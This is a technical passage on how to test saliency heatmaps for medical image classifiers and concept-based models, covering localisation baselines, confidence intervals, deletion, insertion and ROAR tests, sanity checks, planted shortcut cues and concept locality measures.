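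A test of general-purpose AI models shows why this baseline matters. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid an 8 × 8 grid over each X-ray, told the model which finding was present and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. For enlarged hearts, GPT-4 consistently chose central cells and was right 89.1% of the time, while GPT-5 varied its choice more and scored 72.0%. A rule that always names a suitable central cell, without using the image, might have matched GPT-4. Random guessing would have averaged 11.9% across the study's nine findings, which is far too weak a comparison for the heart.

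Another useful baseline is to score each patient's map against the reference region of a different patient with the same finding. If the hit rate is 60% against the patient's own region and 55% against the other patient's, the maps mostly reflect where the finding usually occurs.

### Sampling error and the pass mark

Suppose the heatmaps score 36 hits in 100 images. A standard way to find the range of true hit rates compatible with this result is the Wilson interval,

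$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of images and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. It runs from about 27% to 46%. The hit rate is clearly above 4%, but if a fixed central point hits 30 of the same 100 images, the interval leaves room for the heatmaps to be no better.

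A paired comparison is more sensitive because both methods are tested on the same images. The assessor sets aside the images where both hit or both miss. If the map alone hits 14 images and the fixed point alone hits 8, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that the map is better.

An overall figure can also hide large differences between groups. The 36 hits might consist of 30 in 50 images with large nodules and 6 in 50 with small ones. The intervals would then be 46% to 72% for large nodules and 6% to 24% for small ones, and a hospital looking for early cancers would care mainly about the second. For pneumothorax, the obvious split is between patients with and without a chest drain. It is also useful to split results by age, scanner, hospital and the direction of the X-ray beam.

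Small groups give very wide confidence intervals. Only 16 of the CheXpert X-rays that Chapagai and colleagues used showed a pneumothorax. Six hits in 16 would give an interval of 18% to 61%, which is too wide to support a pass or a fail. Several findings on one patient's X-ray are also not independent, so Chapagai and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling patients.

A pass mark for nodules might therefore require the lower end of the interval to be above the hit rate of the best fixed point, and the hit rate to be at least 80% of the radiologists'. The assessor should record the pass mark, along with the cut-off, the rule for combining outlines and which images count. Many studies count only images on which the classifier detected the finding. This is a fair way to test the maps, but it leaves out the patients whose disease the classifier missed.

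### The resolution limit

Grad-CAM cannot show detail finer than the grid it works on. A standard network reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image to a final grid of 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. On an X-ray 43 cm across, a cell spans about 61 mm, while a nodule 10 pixels wide measures about 19 mm.

Such a nodule covers about 79 pixels and a cell covers 1,024, so a map that marks only the right cell has an IoU of just 79 / 1,024 = 0.08. Scores in the pointing game are also low, because when software stretches the small grid smoothly to full size, the brightest point usually falls at the centre of a cell. If the nodule is equally likely to lie anywhere in the cell, it covers the centre about 8% of the time, so a map that picked the right cell for every patient would have a hit rate of about 8%.

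One remedy is to accept a point within a margin around the region. With a margin of 18 pixels, every correct cell counts as a hit, but the random baseline rises from 0.16% to about 3.3%, so the assessor has to recompute it. Gosai and colleagues instead counted a cell as correct if the region covered at least half of it. For the 4.4% of images in which no cell met this threshold, they accepted any overlap.

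Larger images help only if the grid becomes finer relative to the body. Chapagai and colleagues used 320-pixel images and got 10 × 10 cells, each about 43 mm wide on the same X-ray. Some saliency methods, such as Integrated Gradients, avoid the grid by scoring each pixel separately. But in the comparison by Saporta and colleagues, Integrated Gradients generally located findings less accurately than Grad-CAM, so a more detailed map is not necessarily a more accurate one.

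### The 2022 benchmark

That comparison covered seven saliency methods and ten chest X-ray findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

According to the preprint, Grad-CAM's hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists' in relative terms (95% interval 15.0% to 43.2%), and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. The conditions favoured Grad-CAM, since Saporta and colleagues scored only images on which the classifier had correctly detected the finding. They also combined 30 trained networks, and a single network had a lower IoU on every finding.

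A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to where its heatmaps fall. For support devices (tubes, wires and similar objects), the AUC was 0.969, among the highest of the ten, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. These objects are often long and thin, so they are easy to miss on a coarse grid.

Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). Both often have vague borders, so the radiologists' outlines may have differed so much that their IoU was easy to exceed. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding.

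### Newer networks and vision-language models

Later studies by Chapagai's and Gosai's teams used the same collection of X-rays and expert outlines. So did *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven vision-language models. These models learn from images paired with text, so a user can request a map for a finding by naming it. The table gives hit rates on this collection, with a dash where a study has no radiologist comparison.

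| Study | System | Hit rate | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues | DenseNet-121, convolutional, with Grad-CAM | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| Chapagai and colleagues | ViT-B/16, a transformer, with Grad-CAM | 38.1% | 88.8% |
| Gosai and colleagues | GPT-5, naming a grid cell | 49.7% | 80.1% |
| Gosai and colleagues | GPT-4, naming a grid cell | 39.1% | 80.1% |
| Gosai and colleagues | MedGemma, a medical model, naming a grid cell | 17.7% | 80.1% |
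| Luo and colleagues | CARZero, the best of seven vision-language models | 33.4% | – |
| Luo and colleagues | CLIP, trained on general images | 3.2% | – |

The studies are not directly comparable because they covered different findings and calculated their scores differently. Chapagai's team pooled 520 findings, which gives common findings more weight, while the other two averaged across types of finding. Within each study, no system came close to the radiologists where there was a comparison, and the older design often performed well. Gosai and colleagues quote 59.9% for the convolutional network from the 2022 benchmark, higher than for any of the three models they tested.

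Hit rates also vary greatly by hospital and finding. A DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues trained on CXR14 hit 48.7% of the annotated findings in that collection and 32.7% of those from two hospitals in Hanoi. The mix of findings differed, so the hospital alone does not explain the gap. The rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts in CXR14 and 5.3% for pleural thickening in Hanoi. The 96.4% is much less impressive than it looks, because a fixed point can also do well on the heart.

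Grad-CAM may be partly responsible for the transformer's low scores. In CXR14, the transformer's Grad-CAM map never peaked on a pneumothorax, and its Grad-CAM results agreed poorly with those of two other saliency methods, LIME and SHAP. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) found that maps of a transformer's internal attention generally did better than Grad-CAM but worse than methods designed for transformers. *CLARiTy* reports that attention maps combined across layers locate findings less reliably than class activation maps, the family to which Grad-CAM belongs. Both claims can be true, since class activation maps may work well on convolutional networks and badly on transformers. An assessor should therefore try more than one saliency method before concluding that a transformer uses the wrong region.

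Among the vision-language models, CARZero hit 83.7% of pneumonias in one collection but only 5.6% of pneumothoraces in another. Luo and colleagues also report IoU at the best cut-off found by a search from 0 to 1, which inflates the score if the search uses the test images. The search can even make a useless map look informative. CLIP and BiomedCLIP, two of the weakest models, have the same IoU as each other for pneumonia (11.97%) and for pneumothorax (1.64%). Most likely, the search chose a cut-off of 0 for both models, so the marked region was the entire image and the IoU was just the average share of the image that the disease covered.

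A radiologist who reviewed the errors judged only 6.3% of GPT-5's choices anatomically implausible, against 18.0% of GPT-4's, although both models placed one collapsed lung on the patient's shoulder. Gosai's team ran GPT-5 within a month of its release in August 2025, so newer models may do better. The model received the finding and only had to locate it, so the cell it named is closer to a detector's mark than to a heatmap.

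### What a score can't settle

Even when the average hit rate is good, a well-placed map may not make an individual prediction trustworthy. Chapagai and colleagues measured each map's enrichment, or how strongly it concentrated on the chest. In most positive calls, right or wrong, the map was on the chest. For DenseNet-121, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong positive calls. When the researchers used enrichment to separate correct calls from wrong ones, the AUC was 0.484 in CXR14, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.618 in Hanoi. The classifier's confidence separated them better, with AUCs of 0.646 and 0.685 respectively. The chest is a much larger target than a lesion, so a finer measure than enrichment over the whole chest might do better.

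A low localisation score is ambiguous too. As Saporta and colleagues point out, the classifier may have used the wrong part of the image and the map may have shown this correctly, which is the problem saliency maps are supposed to reveal. Alternatively, the classifier may have used the right part and the map may have shown the wrong one, in which case the hospital could reject a sound classifier. Both can also fail at once. A high score does not prove that the classifier used the region, either. To find that out, an assessor has to change the image and see whether the output changes.

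## Testing whether the highlighted region drove the prediction

Suppose a classifier scores an X-ray for a disease by adding up two features, a lesion and a text marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

$$\text{score} = 1 \times \text{lesion} + 4 \times \text{marker}$$

An image with both features scores 5. Hiding the lesion lowers the score to 4, and hiding the marker lowers it to 1. As with the air pocket and the chest drain earlier, a heatmap that highlights the lesion is well placed but unfaithful. A faithful heatmap highlights the marker and so exposes a shortcut. This classifier gives a score of 4 to a healthy patient at the marker hospital and 1 to a patient with the disease at any other hospital.

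### Four combinations of localisation and faithfulness

What an assessor should do depends on both properties. In two rows of the table, swapped weights make the classifier mainly use the lesion.

| Localisation | Faithfulness | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Score is 4 × lesion + 1 × marker; map on the lesion | Keep the map, and still check accuracy with and without the marker |
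| Good | Poor | Score is 1 × lesion + 4 × marker; map on the lesion | Withdraw the map and test the classifier for shortcuts |
| Poor | Good | Score is 1 × lesion + 4 × marker; map on the marker | Keep the map for auditing, and hold back the classifier until someone has identified what the map highlights |
| Poor | Poor | Score is 4 × lesion + 1 × marker; map on the marker | Discard the map, try another saliency method and draw no conclusion about the classifier |

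A well-placed but unfaithful map does the most harm, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. A faithful map that highlights an area outside the reference region doesn't always mean the classifier used a shortcut. A large pneumothorax can push the heart and windpipe towards the other side of the chest, and a classifier that responds to this shift is using real evidence, even if the experts outlined only the air. A radiologist should look at the highlighted area before anyone concludes that the classifier is wrong to use it.

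### Deletion, insertion and removal by region

The simplest faithfulness test is an occlusion test, which hides the highlighted region once and records the change in output. The deletion test repeats this for the whole ranking of pixels in a map:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest value on the map to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fill, such as black, and record the probability of the class.
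3. Replace the next few per cent, and continue until the fill covers the image.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels replaced, and compute the area under the curve.

The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the top-ranked, and measures the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability. A low area is good because it means the probability fell as soon as the top-ranked pixels were gone. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is good.

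Suppose the toy X-ray has four equal regions: the marker, the lesion and two empty ones. If a map ranks the marker first and the lesion second, the deletion curve is 1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, as shares of the full score, and the area under it is 0.175. If the map ranks the lesion first and the marker second, the curve is 1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 and the area is 0.325. The insertion areas are 0.825 with the marker first and 0.675 with the lesion first. Lower deletion areas and higher insertion areas are better, so the map that ranks the marker first correctly scores better on both tests.

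In this example, the deletion and insertion areas always add up to 1 because each region contributes a fixed amount and a blank image scores 0. In a real network they may not, because one region's effect can depend on the others. Removing regions in random order gives an average deletion area of 0.5 here, but the area can be much lower in a real network, since scattered black pixels may corrupt the image wherever they are. An assessor should therefore also test random order and report how much better the map does by comparison.

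Iterative removal of features (IROF) divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, ranks them by their average value on the map and removes them one by one. The score is the area above the curve, so higher is better. Removing a whole superpixel takes out a structure at once, whereas a network can often infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours.

All three tests measure how strongly the top-ranked areas affect this classifier's output under one kind of fill. They cannot show that the evidence is medically sound, and a map that highlights the marker would score well on all of them.

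### Why hiding pixels can mislead

Covering part of an X-ray with a black square produces an image unlike the complete X-rays the network was trained on. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change because of this difference, even if the hidden pixels held no evidence.

The fill can also look like evidence of disease. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black patch over the lung might look like more air and raise the score for a collapsed lung. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 0.90, and hiding the edge of the lung changes the score to 0.93 with a black fill, 0.70 with average grey and 0.45 with realistic healthy lung. Depending on the fill, an assessor could conclude that the edge counts slightly against the disease, matters a little or supplies half the score.

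Even the shape of the hidden area can carry information. If the tester hides a chest drain by filling in exactly its pixels, the filled area is still shaped like a drain.

Hiding one region at a time fails to show what drove the prediction when either of two cues is enough to produce it. If the toy score were the larger of the two features instead of a weighted sum, hiding only the lesion or only the marker would leave the score at 1, while hiding both would reduce it to 0.

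Several repairs make the results more trustworthy:

- Repeat the test with several fills, and rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them.
- Hide a control patch of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, and compare the two changes.
- Cover the region with a plain shape and a margin, so that the outline doesn't reveal what was there.
- Hide suspected cues together as well as separately.
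- Add the cue to images that lack it. An X-ray with a pasted text marker looks much more like a real X-ray than one with a black square does.
- Replace the region with realistic tissue. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that generates altered chest X-rays for finding shortcuts.

Generated images need checking as well. If software removes a drain and also makes the lung look healthier, the assessor can't tell which change lowered the score. A radiologist should review a sample of the images, and the assessor should measure how much each image changed outside the intended region.

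### Akter and colleagues' brain-tumour experiment

Akter and colleagues applied deletion, insertion and IROF to a network that classifies brain tumours as meningioma, glioma or pituitary tumour. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists. They compared standard training with training that adds Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, the consistency objective mentioned earlier.

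Write $M(x_i)$ for the Grad-CAM map of image $i$, and $A_i$ for a random crop or flip. The extra loss for one image in a batch of $n$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(A_i(M(x_i)),\, M(A_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big(\text{sim}(A_i(M(x_i)),\, M(A_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

where sim measures how alike two maps are and $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is small when the altered map resembles the map of the altered image more than it resembles the maps of other images. The team added these losses to the usual classification loss with a weight of 0.25. Training didn't use the tumour outlines, so nothing in the objective directly rewarded the network for highlighting tumours.

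The team divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five groups.

| Measure | Better if | Standard training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | High | 93.63% ± 1.91 | 94.87% ± 1.56 |
| Pointing game hit rate | High | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | High | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
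| Insertion area | High | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion area | Low | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| IROF | High | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

The faithfulness measures gave conflicting results, and the changes of 0.05 in insertion and deletion were smaller than the spread between patient groups. The team drew no statistical conclusion from these results and argued only that researchers should measure localisation and faithfulness separately.

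Insertion and IROF also moved in opposite directions within each tumour type. For glioma, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92 while IROF fell from 0.42 to 0.39. For meningioma, insertion fell from 0.96 to 0.90 while IROF rose from 0.44 to 0.53.

These figures may partly reflect how the network handles damaged images. With standard training, the deletion and insertion areas add up to 0.69 + 0.96 = 1.65 for meningioma, but only 0.07 + 0.43 = 0.50 for pituitary tumours. This could be because the network tends to predict meningioma when most of the image is missing. That would keep the meningioma probability high throughout both tests and make the pituitary probability fall early, whatever the map highlighted. The pituitary deletion area of 0.07 would then be weak evidence about the map. A random-order curve for each tumour type could test this.

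The pituitary maps were also the worst placed. Their brightest point fell inside the tumour in 7.13% of images with standard training and 12.67% with consistency training, although accuracy was above 94% with both. A known bias in the dataset could explain this. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports high accuracy even without any information about the tumour, and attributes this to how radiologists selected the slices. The pituitary gland lies at the base of the brain, so a network might recognise the level of the slice from the surrounding anatomy. Akter's team didn't establish whether their network did this.

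The study covers one dataset, one type of network, one saliency method and one random seed. Some training crops kept as little as 8% of the image and may have cut out relevant anatomy. The team showed only examples of maps before and after flipping, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the extra objective made the maps more consistent.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deals with the problem of unfamiliar images by retraining. The tester makes a heatmap for every image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with a constant value, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The new network has seen filled-in pixels during training, so a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the removed pixels held useful information.

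This test requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs for each combination. These 120 runs were too many for the large ImageNet collection, so the comparison used the small images of CIFAR-10.

A more serious limitation for an assessor is that ROAR tests a new network, while the hospital will use the original one. Suppose the tester removes the marker from every image in the toy example. The new network can learn to use the lesion instead, and if the lesion predicts the label equally well, accuracy doesn't fall. The marker would then appear unimportant, although it contributed four-fifths of the original score. According to the 2018 benchmark, accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone. ROAR can therefore help compare saliency methods,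 but it cannot show which features a particular classifier uses.

ROAR also seems to give smooth maps better scores. In the 2021 paper on fine-grained explanation, Grad-CAM scored slightly better than InputIBA, a more detailed method, but the two performed similarly once the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD, a related measure.

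### Randomising the weights

A test that takes much less computation checks whether a saliency method responds to the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) argues that a network's weights contain what it has learned, so a method useful for finding faults should give a different map when the weights change. In the toy model, the gradient is 1 for the lesion and 4 for the marker. If random weights of −2 and 0.5 replace the trained ones, the gradient changes to those values. An edge detector would produce the same map for both models because it doesn't use the weights.

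The tester can randomise all the weights at once, randomise them cumulatively layer by layer, or randomise only one layer. The tester then compares the maps from before and after, using a rank correlation or SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (a different method from plain Grad-CAM) produce maps that do not depend on the weights. In a companion test, the tester trains a second network on shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from the original network's.

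Failing this test is a strong warning, though the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. An assessor should therefore run the test on the kind of image the classifier will be used on.

The test can rule out a saliency method, but passing it doesn't confirm that any individual map is faithful. A method that used the weights only to generate random noise would pass easily, because new weights would produce different noise.

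### Planting a cue with known importance

The tests so far have no known right answer, but a tester can create one by planting a cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to training X-rays of hands from one age group. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other age groups and counted how many switched to the tagged group. They classed a network as reliant if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue they tested.

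A good saliency method should highlight the tag for the reliant network and ignore it for the normal one. The four methods in the study were much better at highlighting the tag than at ignoring it. On the hand X-rays, SSIM between the actual map and an ideal map of the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for the reliant network and still 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal one. On dog photographs, there was almost no difference between the networks, with 0.71 to 0.88 for the reliant network and 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

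Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a similar problem with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second with it on half of each, and a third without it. The first group learned the shortcut, as its AUC fell from 0.92 on test images with the same pattern to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Yet all five saliency methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance in all three groups.

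The team also measured how much of the variation in these importance values each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67%. The watermark's role in training, where it either predicted the animal or was equally common in images of both animals, explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector, which uses no information from any network, also highlighted the watermark. The study did not test Grad-CAM.

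These results don't prove that the maps were unfaithful, because a watermark can affect the output without being a shortcut. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one, so the unfamiliar watermark did disturb them. A network may even need an area that has no connection with the disease. Suppose haze from the scanner brightens the whole X-ray, so that one area shows lesion plus haze and an empty corner shows haze alone. A good classifier could subtract the corner from the first area:

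$$(\text{lesion} + \text{haze}) - \text{haze} = \text{lesion}$$

The corner does not predict the disease, but hiding it changes the score, so a faithful map should highlight it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many saliency methods that give importance to suppressors, including pixel flipping, a test of the same kind as deletion. To call a feature a shortcut, an assessor needs evidence that it affects the output and that it predicts the label in the training data.

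### Limits on what anyone can infer from a map

Some limits are mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. A method is complete if the values $\Phi_j$ that it gives to all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this image and its average output over a baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

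The baseline might be a black image or the training set. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per feature, it gives each feature the value that feature would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a small change to one feature would affect the output, and decides from the map alone. The theorem concerns the user's sensitivity, the rate of correctly detecting an effect, and specificity, the rate of correctly ruling one out. In the worst case over all the models that the user has to tell apart,

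$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A rule that detects 80% of real effects cannot then be guaranteed to rule out more than 20% of absent ones, which is no better than guessing.

The result requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the model family must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the image with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

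The problem arises even in a model with a single feature, such as the brightness of a marker, which ranges from 0 in the baseline to 1 in this image. A complete method must give the marker the value $f(1) - f(0)$, where $f$ is the model's output. In model A, the output rises from 0 to 0.5 at half brightness and then stays flat. In model B, it rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 at full brightness. The marker gets the value 0.5 in both models, but dimming it slightly changes only model B's output. In model C, the output rises from 0 to 0.5 at half brightness and returns to 0 at full brightness. The marker gets the value 0, although dimming it would raise the output.

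The theorem shows that there is no guarantee without further assumptions, but a map may still be informative for a particular network. In the example, 0.5 is exactly how much the outputs of models A and B would fall if the marker went completely dark, since that change reaches the baseline. Grad-CAM is not a complete method, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but that doesn't give it a guarantee either.

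Bilodeau's team also tested Integrated Gradients, SHAP and three simpler methods on three standard image datasets. All five performed close to chance at identifying which individual pixels affected the output. Single pixels are a harsh test for methods that people use to find regions, although the theorem extends to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together, which gives some support for testing whole regions.

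As an alternative to maps, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the feature many times and running the model on each version. This works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In one of their examples, detecting whether ten watermark pixels matter takes about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90% and perfect specificity. With the same settings, their formula for a single pixel gives a sensitivity of $1 - 0.6^5 = 92\%$ after five runs. The number of runs rises steeply with the number of pixels because the pixels can vary in so many combinations. An occlusion test needs far fewer runs because it changes a whole region in one or a few chosen ways, so it can miss effects that other changes would reveal.

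### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

Most of these tests start with a suspected shortcut, such as a drain or a marker. Heatmaps would be more valuable if they could reveal shortcuts that nobody had thought of, and Adebayo and colleagues tested whether they can. They compared maps from networks that relied on a planted cue with maps from normal networks, using images without the cue because those might be all an assessor sees. For the networks trained on tagged hand X-rays, SSIM between the two sets of maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. By the paper's guideline, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ for three methods. This difference would be of little help in practice, because an assessor rarely has a normal version of the network for comparison. When the cue was a blurred background, all the methods did poorly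 at revealing it, even on images that contained it.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without any explanation, the median rating for the network that relied on a planted cue was 4. Heatmaps lowered the median to 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. Only participants who had received the warning and saw scores based on concept activation vectors clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2. Clinicians judging medical images might notice different things.

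*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges this pessimism by arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Looking through maps one by one takes experts a lot of time, so other researchers have tried to make the search more systematic. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, analyse maps statistically across large datasets. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps with maps that divide each image into segments, and reports that the resulting tables reveal shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. Its tests used BAR, an existing image dataset, and a synthetic dataset derived from ImageNet, so its performance on medical images remains to be shown. People can also manipulate explanations, so an assessor should generate the maps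 independently.

Some shortcuts have no visible location. Achara and colleagues point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) that networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan even where people can't see the cues. A radiologist could look at a perfectly faithful map of such a shortcut and see only normal anatomy. Comparing the classifier's accuracy across sexes, scanners and hospitals is a better way to look for these shortcuts, if the hospital has recorded those details.

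Heatmaps can also suggest what to change in the next experiment. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* used heatmaps and compared networks trained on differently prepared scans. Skull-stripping, the digital removal of the skull from a scan, improved accuracy, but the researchers concluded that it also led the network to use brain volume as an artificial cue.

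## Testing whether a concept score comes from the concept's own region

A correct concept score can still mislead people about which part of the image the network used. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a bird 0.95 for "black tail", and the tail is black. If nearly all the black-tailed birds in the training photographs also had black heads, the network may have inferred the tail's colour from the head. It would then give a similar score if the tail were white or hidden behind a branch. Comparing scores with labels would rarely expose this, because inferring the tail's colour from the head nearly always gives the right answer. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that models whose concept labels were the same for every bird of a species predicted body, wing and tail concepts mainly from the head.

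Such a score is accurate but lacks concept locality, the property that a concept score depends only on the image region where the concept appears. Most tests of locality use birds because of the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) dataset. Its 11,788 photographs of 200 species have labels for the colour and shape of each body part and a point marking its location. Few medical datasets have comparable annotations.

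In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues observed this problem early by computing saliency maps for individual concepts. On CUB photographs where the models had predicted the concept correctly, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". The team also trained concept models on 36,369 knee X-rays, but published maps only for birds. They warned that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept models, so the maps themselves could be wrong. Changing the image gives better evidence of which region a concept score depends on.

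### The region a concept belongs to

Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as a minimal set of features, here pixels, that is enough to predict the concept fully. For "black tail", the region is the pixels of the tail.

Taken literally, the definition fails when concepts are correlated, which is when the test is most needed. If head and tail colours always match in a dataset, the head's pixels also fully predict "black tail", so the head would qualify as the local region. Experts therefore have to choose the region by what the concept means, regardless of correlations in the data. In practice, they draw it as the concept's reference region.

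Some concepts, such as "underexposed image", fill the whole picture. No pixels lie outside the region, so every predictor passes the test, including one that relies on a scanner marking. Raman's team leaves such concepts out. Concepts like widespread scarring are intermediate. The region for scarring is both lungs, so the test can detect reliance on a text marker in the corner but not reliance on a single patch of scar. For these concepts, an assessor has to rely on planted cues and on accuracy in separate patient groups.

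### Three measures of locality

Raman and colleagues propose three measures. In the formulas below, $g_j(x)$ is the score of concept $j$ on image $x$, $c_j(x)$ is the concept's true label (1 or 0), $R_j$ is its region, and $k$ is the number of concepts. Each formula applies to one image, and an assessor would average the results over many images.

The worst-case change is the most that anyone can move a concept's score by altering pixels outside its region:

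$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'\,=\,x \text{ on } R_j} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|$$

Raman's team calls this measure "locality leakage". "Leakage" usually means class information in the concept scores, which this does not measure. The team found the altered image $x'$ with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels outside the concept's region in the direction that changes the score most. The search may miss the true maximum, so the measured value is a lower limit.

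The same-label change compares the image with real images from the dataset $X$ that have the same label for the concept:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x' \in X,\ c_j(x') = c_j(x)} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|$$

Masking covers one region at a time with a constant fill. Write $x_{-i}$ for the image with the region of concept $i$ covered, and $S_j$ for the set of concepts whose regions do not overlap that of concept $j$. Then

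$$\text{relevant} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|g_j(x_{-j}) - g_j(x)\big|$$

$$\text{irrelevant} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i \in S_j}\big|g_j(x_{-i}) - g_j(x)\big|$$

A predictor that respects locality should have a high relevant value and a low irrelevant one.

An invented predictor for "black tail" shows how these measures can differ:

$$\text{score} = 0.2 \times \text{tail} + 0.8 \times \text{head}$$

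Each part counts as 1 if it is black, and 0 if it is another colour or covered. A bird with a black tail and a black head scores 1. Changing the head to white lowers the score to 0.2, so the worst-case change is 0.8. Masking attributes 0.2 to the tail and 0.8 to the head, which also reveals the fault. But if every black-tailed bird in the dataset has a black head, they all score 1 and the same-label change is 0. A single black-tailed bird with a white head would raise it to 0.8.

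The same-label change has a more basic weakness, because its formula fixes only the label and the concept's own region can still change. A predictor that uses only the tail might give 0.95 to a glossy black tail and 0.60 to a faded one. Its same-label change would be at least 0.35, even though the predictor respects locality perfectly. A predictor that uses only the head would have a same-label change of 0 if it gave 1 to every black-tailed bird in the dataset and 0 to every other bird. The measure therefore shows how consistent the scores are across images, not which region they come from. An assessor could fix this by keeping the tail's pixels and taking the rest of the image from another real photograph, although this would leave a visible seam.

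### Results on shapes, birds and everyday scenes

Raman's team first tested CBMs on drawings in which each location holds either a square or a triangle. Each location has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The shapes are independent of each other, so a CBM can't learn to predict a concept from the shape at another location.

All the networks reached perfect accuracy on these drawings, but their worst-case change was at least 0.4. This change generally rose with depth, and every network with seven layers exceeded 0.9. Depth seemed to matter more than size or receptive field, since seven-layer networks still reached 1.0 when the researchers held either constant. Training against altered images left it between 0.6 and 0.9. Stopping training early or penalising large weights lowered it only when accuracy also fell.

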